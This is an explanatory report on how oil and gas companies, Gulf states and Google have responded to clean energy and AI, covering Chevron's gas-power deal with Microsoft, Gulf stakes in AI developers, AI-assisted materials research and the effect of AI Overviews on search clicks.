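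An oil company can replace its own business, but the best-known example has not encouraged others. Ørsted, a Danish energy company, sold its oil and gas fields and became a leading builder of offshore wind farms. Rising costs later forced it to stop paying a dividend. Mining Day's *BP's Crisis Marks the Tombstone for Big Oil's Green Pivot* reported that Ørsted's shares were 56 per cent below their level at the end of 2019. Andy Brown, a former Shell executive on Ørsted's board, said the pressure from investors over emissions "is off".

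### The industry's share of renewable power

*Oil and gas industry's marginal share of global renewable energy*, published in *Nature Sustainability* in October 2025, estimates that the 250 largest oil and gas companies owned about 1.42 per cent of the world's operating renewable capacity, as quoted in Outlook Business' *World's Largest Oil, Gas Companies Involved in Under 1.5% Renewable Energy Projects*. These companies produce 88 per cent of the world's oil and gas. Researchers in Barcelona traced their stakes in 3,166 wind, solar, hydroelectric and geothermal projects.

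That comes to roughly 65 gigawatts. Reccessary's *Big Oil isn't part of the clean energy push, despite its claims* attributes about 14.6 gigawatts to TotalEnergies, more than a fifth of the group's total, and quotes one of the researchers as saying that American oil and gas companies effectively have none. Renewable sources make up 0.35 per cent of the energy Shell produces, according to ExxonKnews.

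The estimate covers only what the companies owned at the time of the study, so it leaves out projects they had built and sold. It also counts hydroelectric dams, most of which governments or power companies built long before any oil company considered renewables. Leaving dams out would probably raise the industry's share, but not enough to make it a large owner.

Companies and governments together invested more than $4.8 trillion in the energy transition between 2015 and 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Big Oil's Pullback From Clean Energy Matters Less Than You Might Think* (2023), which argues that the five largest oil majors supplied only a small share of the money. On that evidence, their retreat does little direct damage to clean energy.

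### Stakes in fusion

Fusion would make electricity by joining light atoms together, as the sun does. It is still experimental, and oil companies have bought small shares in several start-ups working on it. In 2018 the Italian oil company Eni invested $50 million in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That was less than 2 per cent of the almost $3 billion the start-up had raised by August 2025, although Eni has invested more since 2018. Equinor is also a shareholder.

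Chevron has backed two other American companies, Zap Energy and TAE Technologies, and Shell's venture arm has also backed Zap. In 2022, Zap raised $160 million from Chevron, Shell and other investors, and TAE raised $250 million from Chevron and others. Neither oil company has published the size of its stakes.

These investments are hedges, and they would not allow an oil company to shelve fusion. Minority shareholders can't normally close a company, and about fifty companies are working on fusion, as are government laboratories in several countries. Eni has helped its start-up towards the market by agreeing in 2025 to buy more than $1 billion of electricity from the start-up's first planned power station. If AI made fusion much easier to develop, these stakes would give the oil companies a share of the profit but little say over when the power went on sale.

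### Solar, batteries and electric cars without the majors

Oil companies did not stop clean energy from growing worldwide. In the first half of 2025, renewable sources generated more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time, according to *Cracks in the Foundation* by the environmental campaign group NRDC, which takes the figure from the research group Ember. NRDC also cites a forecast that nearly all new generating capacity this decade will be renewable. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than a fifth of new cars sold in 2024. In its 2016 outlook, Exxon expected fully electric cars to reach 10 per cent of sales by 2040, but they passed that share by 2023.

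Chinese companies did much of this. They have more than 80 per cent of global capacity at every main stage of solar panel production and make about three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. China imports most of its oil, so its government had a security reason to support electric cars, much as foreign threats pushed Japan's rulers towards industry. Western oil companies had no influence over Chinese regulators, and they could not have bought enough of the factories, because Chinese governments would not have allowed it and new manufacturers kept appearing, as the ten rivals did in the buyout example.

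Some of the demand that led to those factories came from Europe. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the panels. Although American oil companies could help keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, they could not repeal Germany's price guarantee.

Delay in one large country can still slow the technology elsewhere. The price of solar panels has historically fallen by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled, so when any country buys fewer panels, prices fall more slowly for everyone. This probably happened in the 1980s, when American demand collapsed because federal subsidies ended and oil prices fell. There is no good evidence that oil companies brought about the cut in subsidies. Delay also does lasting harm even when it fails to save the old product, because much of the carbon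 dioxide released in the meantime stays in the air for centuries.

The effect of political resistance is clearest in the United States, where electric cars made up only about a tenth of new sales in 2024, compared with almost half in China. Incumbents other than oil companies were also involved. In 2024 the United States put a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, mainly to protect its own carmakers. The tariff keeps the cheapest models out.

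Oil-producing countries do not always resist electric cars. Nearly nine in ten new cars sold in Norway in 2024 were fully electric, after decades of tax breaks for buyers. Norway exports almost all its oil, so it lost little by cutting petrol use at home, and Equinor, which is two-thirds state-owned, still plans to increase production.

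## Gas producers, Gulf oil states and the building of AI

Advanced AI could eventually undermine fossil fuels, for example by finding materials for much better batteries, but so far AI has increased demand for them. AI developers train and run their models in data centres, which need electricity day and night, and American companies are building gas-fired power plants to supply them. The oil-rich Gulf states are among those with the most to lose from a cheap replacement for oil, and they have bought shares in leading AI developers that might help to invent one.

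### More gas plants for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets. Its *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) estimates that American investment in gas-fired power nearly tripled in 2025, to $32 billion, and will pass $50 billion in 2026. Part of the increase comes from higher equipment prices. Worldwide, companies ordered 130 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2025, the most in 25 years. One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes.

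American data centres ordered about $24 billion worth of gas turbines for their own sites between January 2025 and March 2026, more than any country ordered except the United States itself. The IEA expects American electricity demand to grow by about 2 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030, and data centres to account for half of that growth. It also expects the United States to overtake China in 2026 in spending on fossil-fuel power plants (Gabbatiss, 2026, *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*).

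Gas producers gain less from the AI build-out than the spending on it suggests. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *How AI’s Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas* (2026) reports forecasts that data centres will add 3 to 6 billion cubic feet a day to American gas demand by 2030, or about 3 to 6 per cent of today's total. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* found no general lift in energy companies' share prices since the launch of ChatGPT. The shares that had become more closely tied to AI were those of turbine and electrical equipment makers, some nuclear companies and some energy start-ups. ExxonMobil and Chevron beat forecasts in the third quarter of 2026, but ABC News' *ExxonMobil and Chevron top Q3 estimates on higher prices and strong output* (2026) attributes this to higher prices and record production.

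Companies have also announced many more gas plants than they are likely to finish. Much of the planned capacity is behind the meter, meaning it would generate electricity on the customer's own site without using the public grid. By January 2026, Martos (2026), in *Betting big on data centers*, counted almost 252 gigawatts of gas power in development in the United States, more than a third of it to supply data centres on site. The research firm Cleanview reached a similar figure in August, according to Gulf News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists fewer projects.

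| On-site power for data centres | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Planned at about 60 sites into the early 2030s (Cleanview) | 97 |
| Gas projects in the United States on the IEA's list | 47 |
| Gas capacity that the IEA thinks may be running by 2030, mostly in the United States | 15 to 27 |
| Running in August 2026 (Cleanview) | about 2 |

The IEA found from satellite images that land clearing or construction had started at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects. A data centre that trains AI can change its power use by more than half of its capacity within a second. Without a grid to absorb those swings, it needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand, which makes private plants expensive.

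### Chevron's contract with Microsoft

In June 2026 Chevron agreed to supply power to a Microsoft data centre in Reeves County, West Texas, for 20 years. The power plant, Project Kilby, would have a capacity of 2.67 gigawatts, and Chevron expects it to deliver its first power in 2028. Kilby will start without a connection to the Texas grid, although it could join later. Blum (2026), in *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil*, points out that Chevron can therefore go ahead despite Governor Greg Abbott's temporary freeze on new grid connections for data centres.

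The site is in the Permian Basin, where oil wells also produce gas, often more than pipelines can carry. Producers there sometimes pay others to take their gas, according to *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026). Kilby would give Chevron a nearby buyer. At typical turbine efficiencies, the plant would burn about half a billion cubic feet of gas a day at full output. It should also help Chevron's oil business, since a producer that can't get rid of its gas may have to limit oil production.

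Chevron got the contract partly because it had reserved large turbines from GE Vernova before it had a customer, when buyers already faced long waits for them. An executive involved in the project told Argus that the early orders were "critical" to winning the deal. Chevron's development partner is Engine No. 1, an investment firm that in 2021 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board after criticising the company's lack of a plan for a world using less oil.

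Several parties share the risk. Most importantly, the contract is "take-or-pay", as Chevron told investors in its second-quarter remarks, so Microsoft must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses the power. The contract should run until about 2050, and Microsoft bears most of the loss on Kilby if demand for AI falls or a new energy source makes gas power look expensive in 2040. Chevron also says the income will not depend on oil and gas prices, though it has not published the pricing formula.

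Chevron still carries the risk that construction will be late or cost too much. People familiar with the talks put the cost at about $7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft turns to Chevron's gas to power a Texas data centre*. Engine No. 1 can buy half of the project and pay half of its costs. Chevron also plans to borrow against the contract, which would pass some of the risk to lenders. Chevron had not made its final investment decision when it announced the deal, but expected to by the end of 2026.

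Kilby is a small project for Chevron. The company hopes for a return in the mid-teens, or about $1 billion a year on $7 billion. Its cash flow is about $30 billion a year, according to Wiseman (2026), in *Chevron Signs Behind-the-Meter Power Pact with Microsoft for West Texas Data Center*. Chevron says it is in advanced talks about more such plants. It also intends to use some of the data centre's computing capacity for tasks such as finding oil and getting more out of its thousands of wells. If that works, AI will make oil cheaper to produce, which would help oil compete with whatever else AI makes cheaper.

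### ExxonMobil, pipeline companies and Big Tech's own plants

ExxonMobil has mostly offered data centres carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a gas plant's exhaust so that a company can store it underground. This would make gas power more acceptable to customers with climate targets. The utility NextEra Energy is planning a 1.2-gigawatt plant for data centres and is working with ExxonMobil on capture and storage. Carbon capture would keep gas in use under strict climate rules and let oil companies use their pipelines and geologists. It is a good example of steering, but it adds to the cost of each plant, and most of the gas plants now planned for data centres do not include it.

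Pipeline and oilfield companies are also entering the business of powering data centres. The pipeline operator Williams agreed to build a 2.5-gigawatt plant in Texas for an unnamed technology company under a 20-year contract, according to NS Energy's *Williams to build 2.5GW Project Argo power plant in Texas*. Williams is spending about $17 billion on more than 5 gigawatts of such projects. The oilfield contractor Halliburton owns a fifth of VoltaGrid, which builds power systems for data centres.

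Technology companies are also paying for gas plants without an oil major. Amazon confirmed in August 2026 that it was financing a private 7.65-gigawatt gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, larger than any now running in the United States. Its permit allows more than 30 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, according to ARY News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centers* (2026), though plants seldom emit as much as their permits allow. Amazon says it designed the site to move to the grid when a connection becomes available.

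Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reportedly took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for about $3.4 billion. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has proposed a $24 billion gas plant and computing centre in Texas, which local officials have not yet approved. Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026) also reports that Elon Musk plans to cast turbine blades at SpaceX because a blade shortage is limiting the supply of turbines. Google will buy the output of a 702-megawatt plant in Wyoming that uses fuel cells to generate electricity from gas without burning it, according to The Vanguard USA's *AEP plans $4B, 702-MW Bloom fuel cell plant for Google* (2026).

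These purchases weaken the idea that oil companies control AI's power supply. Data centre owners can buy fuel from dozens of companies and generators from several, so no gas producer has the hold over data centres that AT&T had over telephones.

### The AI Infrastructure Coalition and the argument about China

Gas producers and technology companies now lobby together. The AI Infrastructure Coalition started in November 2025 under the former senator Kyrsten Sinema. Its members include ExxonMobil, the utility Duke Energy, Google, Microsoft, Meta and several data-centre developers, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of both industries. The coalition supports President Trump's AI Action Plan, which promises faster permits and lighter environmental rules for data centres and the power plants that serve them. The main data-centre trade association has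 also joined fossil-fuel companies in lobbying for faster energy permits. Some developers asked for Clean Air Act exemptions that would let their generators pollute more, but had not received them.

The coalition cannot have written the AI Action Plan, which Trump published in July 2025, four months before the coalition began. But the gas industry was making its case before the coalition existed. In March 2024 the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank with close links to the oil industry, set up the National Center for Energy Analytics with help from a foundation connected to an oil and gas company. DeSmog's *No, the U.S. Doesn’t Need Fossil Fuels to Win* (2025) reports that the centre's director, Mark Mills, argued in articles and then before Congress that the United States needs fossil fuels to stay ahead of China in AI. The American Gas Association and Chevron's chief executive,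 Mike Wirth, made similar arguments in 2025. So did the energy secretary, Chris Wright, a former gas executive.

Many people who want less gas accept that AI matters to national security and that data centres need a lot of power soon, but they dispute the claim that only gas can provide it. Safak Yucel, who studies sustainable business at Georgetown University, called that claim "absolutely false". Critics point out that solar panels and wind turbines with batteries can supply steady power in much of the country, and that the makers of large gas turbines have sold years of output in advance. About 95 per cent of the projects waiting to join the American grid are renewable, according to an industry association, though developers abandon many queued projects. China, the rival in the national security argument, installed 117 gigawatts of onshore wind in 2025 alone.

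A threat from abroad made some nineteenth-century rulers accept technologies they would otherwise have blocked. The gas industry instead uses a foreign threat to influence which fuel AI runs on. The federal government has accepted much of the industry's argument. An executive order of July 2025 offered faster federal approval to data-centre power projects that use gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal energy, but not wind or solar. A tax law signed the same month phases out federal incentives for wind and solar projects that begin construction after 4 July 2026. The IEA expects these projects to continue at a slower but healthy pace in 2026 and 2027, with much more uncertainty afterwards. New investment decisions for offshore wind, which needs federal permits, stopped after 2024.

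It is hard to say how much of this the gas industry caused, because Trump has disliked wind turbines for years and members of Congress wanted the money from the tax credits for other purposes. The technology companies in the coalition lose from the change because they are among the largest buyers of wind and solar power. They agree with ExxonMobil on permits but not on tax credits. In March 2026 three Democratic senators asked eight companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain why they chose gas for twelve planned data centres, according to *Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Heinrich Probe AI Companies*, from Senator Chris Van Hollen's office.

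### Why data-centre owners choose gas

The simplest explanation for private power plants is that data-centre owners are in a hurry. Connecting to the grid can take years, and a company racing to train a better model loses more by waiting than by overpaying for electricity. Texas has received connection requests for 180 gigawatts of data centres, about twice the capacity of all the world's large commercial data centres. Many of the requests are speculative, but all of them lengthen the queue. A private plant avoids the queue and some of the political anger over rising household bills. In March 2026 seven large technology companies promised Trump that they would pay for the new power they need, which gave them another reason to build their own plants.

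The account of Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's New Energies division, supports this explanation. He says that when the AI boom began, the technology companies wanted to talk only about renewable power, and Chevron had little to offer them. They became interested in gas about two years ago, when they realised that the grid could not grow fast enough. On this account, a power shortage rather than lobbying changed their minds. Gustavson has an interest in selling gas, but Microsoft's purchases changed in the same direction over the same years.

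Gas may not remain the fastest way to power data centres. Waiting times for the most efficient turbines have reached five years, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas gets large data centres running sooner than the grid would. Companies that ordered turbines early, as Chevron did, have an advantage over later buyers. Most data-centre owners would still prefer a grid connection, which on many grids would mean buying a mixture of gas, nuclear and renewable power.

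Technology companies also spend heavily on energy sources other than gas. They signed about 40 per cent of the world's corporate power purchase agreements in 2025. Google bought Intersect Power, a developer of solar and battery projects. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, which allowed the owner to plan its reopening. Google buys geothermal power in Nevada from Fervo Energy, a start-up that uses drilling methods from the shale oil industry.

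The largest commitments are to small modular reactors, which would be partly factory-built. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that conditional agreements between data-centre operators and developers of these reactors rose from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. Only one American company has regulatory approval for such a design, so most of this capacity may arrive late or not at all. But a buyer's promise helps a developer raise money, as Eni's agreement did for its fusion start-up. A technology company can thus buy gas for 2028 while paying others to develop reactors that could make gas unnecessary in the 2040s.

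### Gulf states as owners of AI

The Gulf states have more at stake than Chevron, since oil and gas pay for much of their public spending. They also have large state investment funds, some of which now hold shares in AI developers.

| Investor | Owner | Stakes in AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund and the AI company G42 set it up in 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | State of Qatar | Anthropic, xAI |
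| Humain | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | xAI |

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs MGX, one of the first four shareholders of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI. In October 2025 the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, agreed on preliminary terms to buy a minority stake in Humain.

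These stakes are still small as hedges. Saudi Arabia earned more than $200 billion from oil exports in 2024, so Humain's $3 billion stake would have to grow about seventyfold to match one year's exports. The funds have made many other technology investments, and a developer that built transformative AI might grow enormously. But a few per cent of even a very valuable company would probably not replace a country's oil income.

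The Gulf states also want to host AI. The UAE is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts, and G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans about 6 gigawatts of data centres by 2034, including a 500-megawatt one for xAI. A country with cheap gas and plenty of sun can use both to power data centres and sell the computing abroad without shipping any fuel.

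### The 2026 war in the Gulf

The war with Iran that began at the end of February 2026 damaged both parts of this plan. It badly disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Gulf oil and gas. The IEA counted more than 30 damaged energy facilities in the region, including 2 of the 14 production lines at Qatar's Ras Laffan plant, which cools gas into a liquid (LNG) for export. Repairs there may take several years. Repairs across the region will cost tens of billions of dollars, and the IEA warns that Gulf governments may therefore invest less abroad. High oil prices helped producers elsewhere, but countries such as Kuwait and Iraq had no other export route and lost much of their income.

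Iranian drones also hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AI developers choosing where to build now have to weigh cheap energy against the risk of attack, and insurers will also consider that risk. The war may also make Gulf rulers keener to own AI companies based elsewhere, because the value of shares in an American developer doesn't depend on exports through the Strait of Hormuz. Whether they can still afford to buy them depends on how quickly Gulf exports recover.

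### What influence the stakes carry

Gulf funds hold minority shares in AI developers, and no published terms give them control over what a developer researches or sells. If a fund wanted to keep one developer out of battery research, others would still sell their models to battery makers. The shares are hedges, like the oil majors' stakes in fusion start-ups. A fund that owns part of three competing developers would gain nothing by damaging one of them.

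Their influence comes more from the money that developers hope to raise next. In a memo leaked in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. He was unhappy that this might enrich dictators, but thought it would be hard to stay at the forefront without such a large source of capital. He also recognised that potential investors in later rounds gain some soft power over a company. Developers listed on a stock exchange need this money less.

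Hosting data centres gives a government a different kind of influence, because it controls the land, the electricity and the local law. The United States limits that influence by deciding which advanced chips can be exported to the host country. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each to G42 and Humain. The data centres are of little use without chips, and Washington can slow later deliveries if it dislikes how a Gulf government behaves.

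### Batteries and solar materials

AI might reduce demand for fossil fuels by speeding up research into their replacements. For oil, the most important replacement is batteries, because most oil goes into transport. In 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, reported using AI to narrow 32 million possible materials for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries charge between its electrodes, to 18 promising candidates. They made one of them and used it in a small working battery, and they think it could cut the lithium needed by up to 70 per cent. The material would still have to survive years of charging and be cheap to manufacture, and lithium-ion batteries took about 15 years after Whittingham's work at Exxon to reach that point.

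Google DeepMind ran a larger search in 2023 and predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A battery maker can't work out from a list of stable crystals which ones to use, so the Microsoft search was more valuable for that purpose because it began with a particular use for the material.

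The best evidence that AI can improve solar power comes from cells that use perovskites, a family of cheap crystals that absorb light well. In 2024 researchers in Germany and elsewhere trained a model on about 100 molecules they had made and tested, then used it to choose others from a virtual library of a million. One of the chosen molecules raised the efficiency of their test cells by about two percentage points, to 26.2 per cent. Perovskite cells wear out faster than silicon ones, which is a bigger obstacle than efficiency. Silicon panels are already so cheap that they are often a minor part of the cost of a solar farm, and AI does less to reduce the cost of land, labour and grid connections.

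### Fusion control and energy efficiency

Fusion reactors have to hold a gas of charged particles inside a magnetic field at over 100 million degrees. The gas is unstable, so the magnets need constant adjustment. In 2022, DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory showed that an AI system could control the magnets of a real experimental reactor and hold the gas in several different shapes. In 2024, a team led from Princeton trained a system to predict one kind of disruptive instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer away from it. DeepMind has since begun working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the start-up in which Eni invests, and Google has agreed to buy half the output of Commonwealth's first commercial plant.

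AI can help control the plasma, which is one obstacle to fusion power. Builders also need walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to make tritium fuel inside the reactor, and a plant cheap enough to compete. Simulations can help with all of these, but builders have to build and run the machines to find out whether they last. Over the next ten years, fusion therefore threatens gas producers much less than cheaper batteries and solar panels do.

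Efficiency gains are the nearest prospect because they need no new physics. DeepMind reported in 2016 that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40 per cent. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, mostly in industry, buildings and transport, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if companies and governments removed the obstacles to using them. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a shortage of digital skills as the largest obstacle.

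### Savings against added demand

AI also increases demand for energy. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity use. AI may also make people richer, and richer people use more energy. The IEA estimates that this would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. The increase is modest because the extra growth would come mostly in services and in rich countries, where energy use rises more slowly than income.

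The estimated savings and the estimated increase are about the same size, so on these figures AI changes total energy use very little by 2035. Both estimates assume AI much like today's, used for tasks that people already understand. They do not cover AI that does most of the research into new energy sources, or that raises economic growth several times over. Shell's 2025 scenarios go a little further on economic growth. In its "Surge" scenario, AI spreads quickly and raises growth, which increases demand for energy and keeps oil and gas in use for longer. An oil company has an interest in that outcome, but the reasoning, though limited, is sound.

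Fossil fuels would lose from faster growth only if their share of energy use fell enough to outweigh the rise in total demand. They now supply about 80 of every 100 units of energy the world uses. If AI raised total demand to 120 units and the shares did not change, fossil fuels would supply 96. They would still supply 80 if their share fell to two-thirds, and only 60 if clean sources grew to half of the total. With transformative AI, both total demand and the clean share could change much more than this, and nobody can say with confidence which would change faster.

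The boom in gas turbines could weaken demand for gas abroad. The IEA reports that American and Middle Eastern orders are making turbines scarce in the countries where the gas industry hopes to sell LNG. The war has also made these countries more nervous about relying on imported fuel. In Vietnam, a developer has asked to replace a planned 4.3-gigawatt LNG plant with solar, wind and batteries. Pakistani households and businesses have bought so many solar panels that the country's LNG plants generated 40 per cent less electricity in the 2025 financial year than in 2022. Lower LNG demand hurts Qatar, which depends on exports, but not an American producer selling gas to a data centre in Texas.

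### When the supplier is also the victim

Data centres' demand for electricity helps gas producers but does almost nothing for oil producers, while better batteries mainly threaten petrol and diesel. Chevron sells both oil and gas, so in the 2030s it could lose petrol sales to a battery that Microsoft's AI helped to design while Microsoft was still paying it for electricity from the Kilby plant. Microsoft's contract would protect the plant's income until about 2050, but Chevron's oilfields have no such contract and would have to sell at the market price.

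Chevron would probably make the same decision even if it knew this in advance. It would keep its profit from Kilby, while other producers would bear most of the industry's losses, just as they would if one oil company started selling electric cars. Refusing would not prevent any of those losses if another producer supplied the data centre instead. To prevent them, the industry would have to act together, but its trade associations are currently lobbying for more data centres.

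The losses would also have to come soon enough to matter to decision-makers. A chief executive who expects to retire in 2032 has little reason to turn down a profitable power plant because a competing battery might arrive in 2038. A Gulf monarchy plans for its heirs and cannot leave the oil business by selling shares, which may be why the Gulf states have bought into AI developers while Chevron has only sold them power.

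If AI produced a much cheaper source of electricity, the alliance between gas producers and technology companies would probably not last. Google and Microsoft have huge electricity bills and would want the new source, and Microsoft would have good reason to buy its way out of the Kilby contract. ExxonMobil and Chevron would then be lobbying against some of the richest companies in the world, and there are few enough of those companies that they could organise easily.

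## Google and search

AI threatened Google's business more directly than Chevron's. A chatbot that answers questions does part of a search engine's job, while Chevron would lose petrol sales to AI only if AI helped somebody build a better battery. Search still brings in about half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's researchers had invented the technology behind modern chatbots, so the company had a chatbot before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

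### From the transformer to AI Mode

In 2017 Google published a paper on the transformer, a type of AI model that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which sets remedies in the antitrust case over search, calls this design the backbone of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Publishing the paper let anyone build on the idea, as other chemists had built on Whittingham's battery work at Exxon.

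Google showed a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI, a far smaller company, launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google followed in early 2023 with Bard, which it later renamed Gemini and kept separate from its search engine.

Google took longer to change the search page itself. A project called Magi led to AI Overviews, model-written summaries of the search results that appear above the usual links. Google made them standard for American users in May 2024 and extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). In 2025 Google added AI Mode, where people can ask a model longer questions and follow up.

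### How a search advertisement earns money

Advertisers bid in an auction to appear with the results for particular searches, and generally pay when someone clicks. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that paid clicks rose by 8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and the price per click by 4 per cent. Together these account for the 12 per cent growth in Google's search revenue that quarter.

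A direct answer at the top of the search page, such as how long to boil an egg, can remove the reason to click on anything. But Google loses money only if the person would have clicked on an advertisement. In an invented example, 80 of every 100 searches are factual questions like this one, which attract no advertisers, and the other 20 are about things to buy and produce five clicks on advertisements at $2 each. If Google answers all 80 factual questions itself, it still earns $10, although other websites lose visitors. If half of the shopping searches move to a chatbot, Google loses $5.

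Which questions move to chatbots therefore matters more to Google than how many do. Witnesses in the search case said in 2025 that shopping questions had not yet moved in large numbers. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected them to, and noted that ChatGPT had just launched a shopping feature.

### Why Google waited

The timing of Google's chatbot releases fits the replacement effect. Google kept LaMDA to itself while no rival was selling anything comparable, then released Bard within months of ChatGPT's launch, when holding back could no longer protect its search business.

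Court testimony shows that Google thought about losing searches, at least later on. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, said that Google tracked whether the app was taking queries from search, which the company called "cannibalization". Hsiao also described a wish to send people with shopping questions from Gemini to search, where Google could show them advertisements. Gemini carried none at the time. The testimony is good evidence of the motive in 2025, but it doesn't establish why Google kept LaMDA inside the company in 2021.

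Google also had reason to fear wrong answers. Language models sometimes state false things fluently, and on their own they know nothing about events after their training. A company that writes answers itself is responsible for errors that would be on somebody else's page if it only returned links. Google's later products suggest that it did worry about this. It added a button to the Gemini app that lets users check an answer against search results, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes its policy of showing a summary only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses".

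Cost also gave Google a reason to hold back chatbots. A model needs more computing power to write an answer than a search engine needs to fetch a list of links, and Google would have had to pay for that across an enormous number of searches, some of which would then earn less. A start-up has far fewer users to pay for. A fourth possibility is that nobody at Google decided to suppress chatbots, and managers gave priority to improving an already successful search engine, as Christensen's theory would predict.

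Testimony in the search monopoly case counts against the simple explanation that Google was guarding its advertising money. The first trial ran from September to November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. No witness said that AI products were a near-term threat to search engines, even though such testimony would have helped Google's defense. If Google's executives saw no immediate threat in 2023, they are unlikely to have been very afraid of one in 2021. They may still have worried about the longer term.

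The four explanations are hard to separate because ChatGPT changed the conditions behind all of them at once. It showed that the public would put up with mistakes, gave Google a competitor, made the expense easier to justify to shareholders, and gave more influence to anyone inside Google who wanted to launch. Each explanation predicts a long wait followed by a rush.

Google's contracts made it safer for the company to wait, whatever its motive. Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default, and the court found that these deals discouraged others from investing in search. Neeva, a start-up that built an AI-based search engine, could not get enough distribution and left the market. ChatGPT reached people through its own website and app, where Google's deals did not apply.

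### Search and chatbots in numbers

Google's share of general search in the United States rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to 89 per cent in 2020. It started well behind in chatbots. Google estimated for the court how many queries each chatbot handled per day in late March 2025.

| Chatbot | Queries per day, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion |
| Meta AI | more than 200 million |
| Gemini | 140 million |
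| Grok | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | 50 million |
| Perplexity | 30 million |

Gemini's share of that total is about 8 per cent, close to the 7 per cent of the American market that OpenAI calculated for it three months earlier. Gemini has grown a great deal since. Its app had a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years. He thought chatbots were the likely cause. But Google's total number of searches did not fall. Its American queries rose by 1.5 to 2 per cent after it introduced AI Overviews, and in the third quarter of 2026 Pichai reported the fastest growth in queries for five years.

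Revenue has grown more slowly than that would suggest. Search brought in $63.35 billion in that quarter, compared with about $56.6 billion a year earlier. Annual growth fell from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, blamed currency movements and weaker spending by some advertisers, and added that AI Mode earns less. He did not say how much less. He also said that most questions in AI Mode are ones people would not otherwise have put to Google. If so, the low rate costs the company little. Alphabet's shares still fell 8.7 per cent in after-hours trading, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*.

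Google also earns money from AI outside advertising. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and sells AI services to businesses, doubled its revenue in a year to $30.7 billion. Its revenue grew by more than twice as many dollars as search revenue did. Alphabet's net income fell by 24 per cent, mainly because of losses on shares in other companies, including SpaceX.

### What AI summaries do to clicks

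The best evidence on who loses from the new search page comes from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 American Chrome users in January 2026 and paid them to install an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension left the search page unchanged for one group, and for another it removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up so that the page looked normal.

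On searches that would trigger a summary, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary links per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it did not, a fall of 38 per cent. Searches that ended without a click were 33 per cent more common when the summary was shown. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Summaries appeared in 42 per cent of searches, so other websites lost roughly ten visits for every 100 searches.

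Clicks on advertisements did not change, and people searched just as often. Google had told reporters in 2025 that it earned money at the same rate from searches with AI Overviews as from the same searches without them, and the experiment supports that claim.

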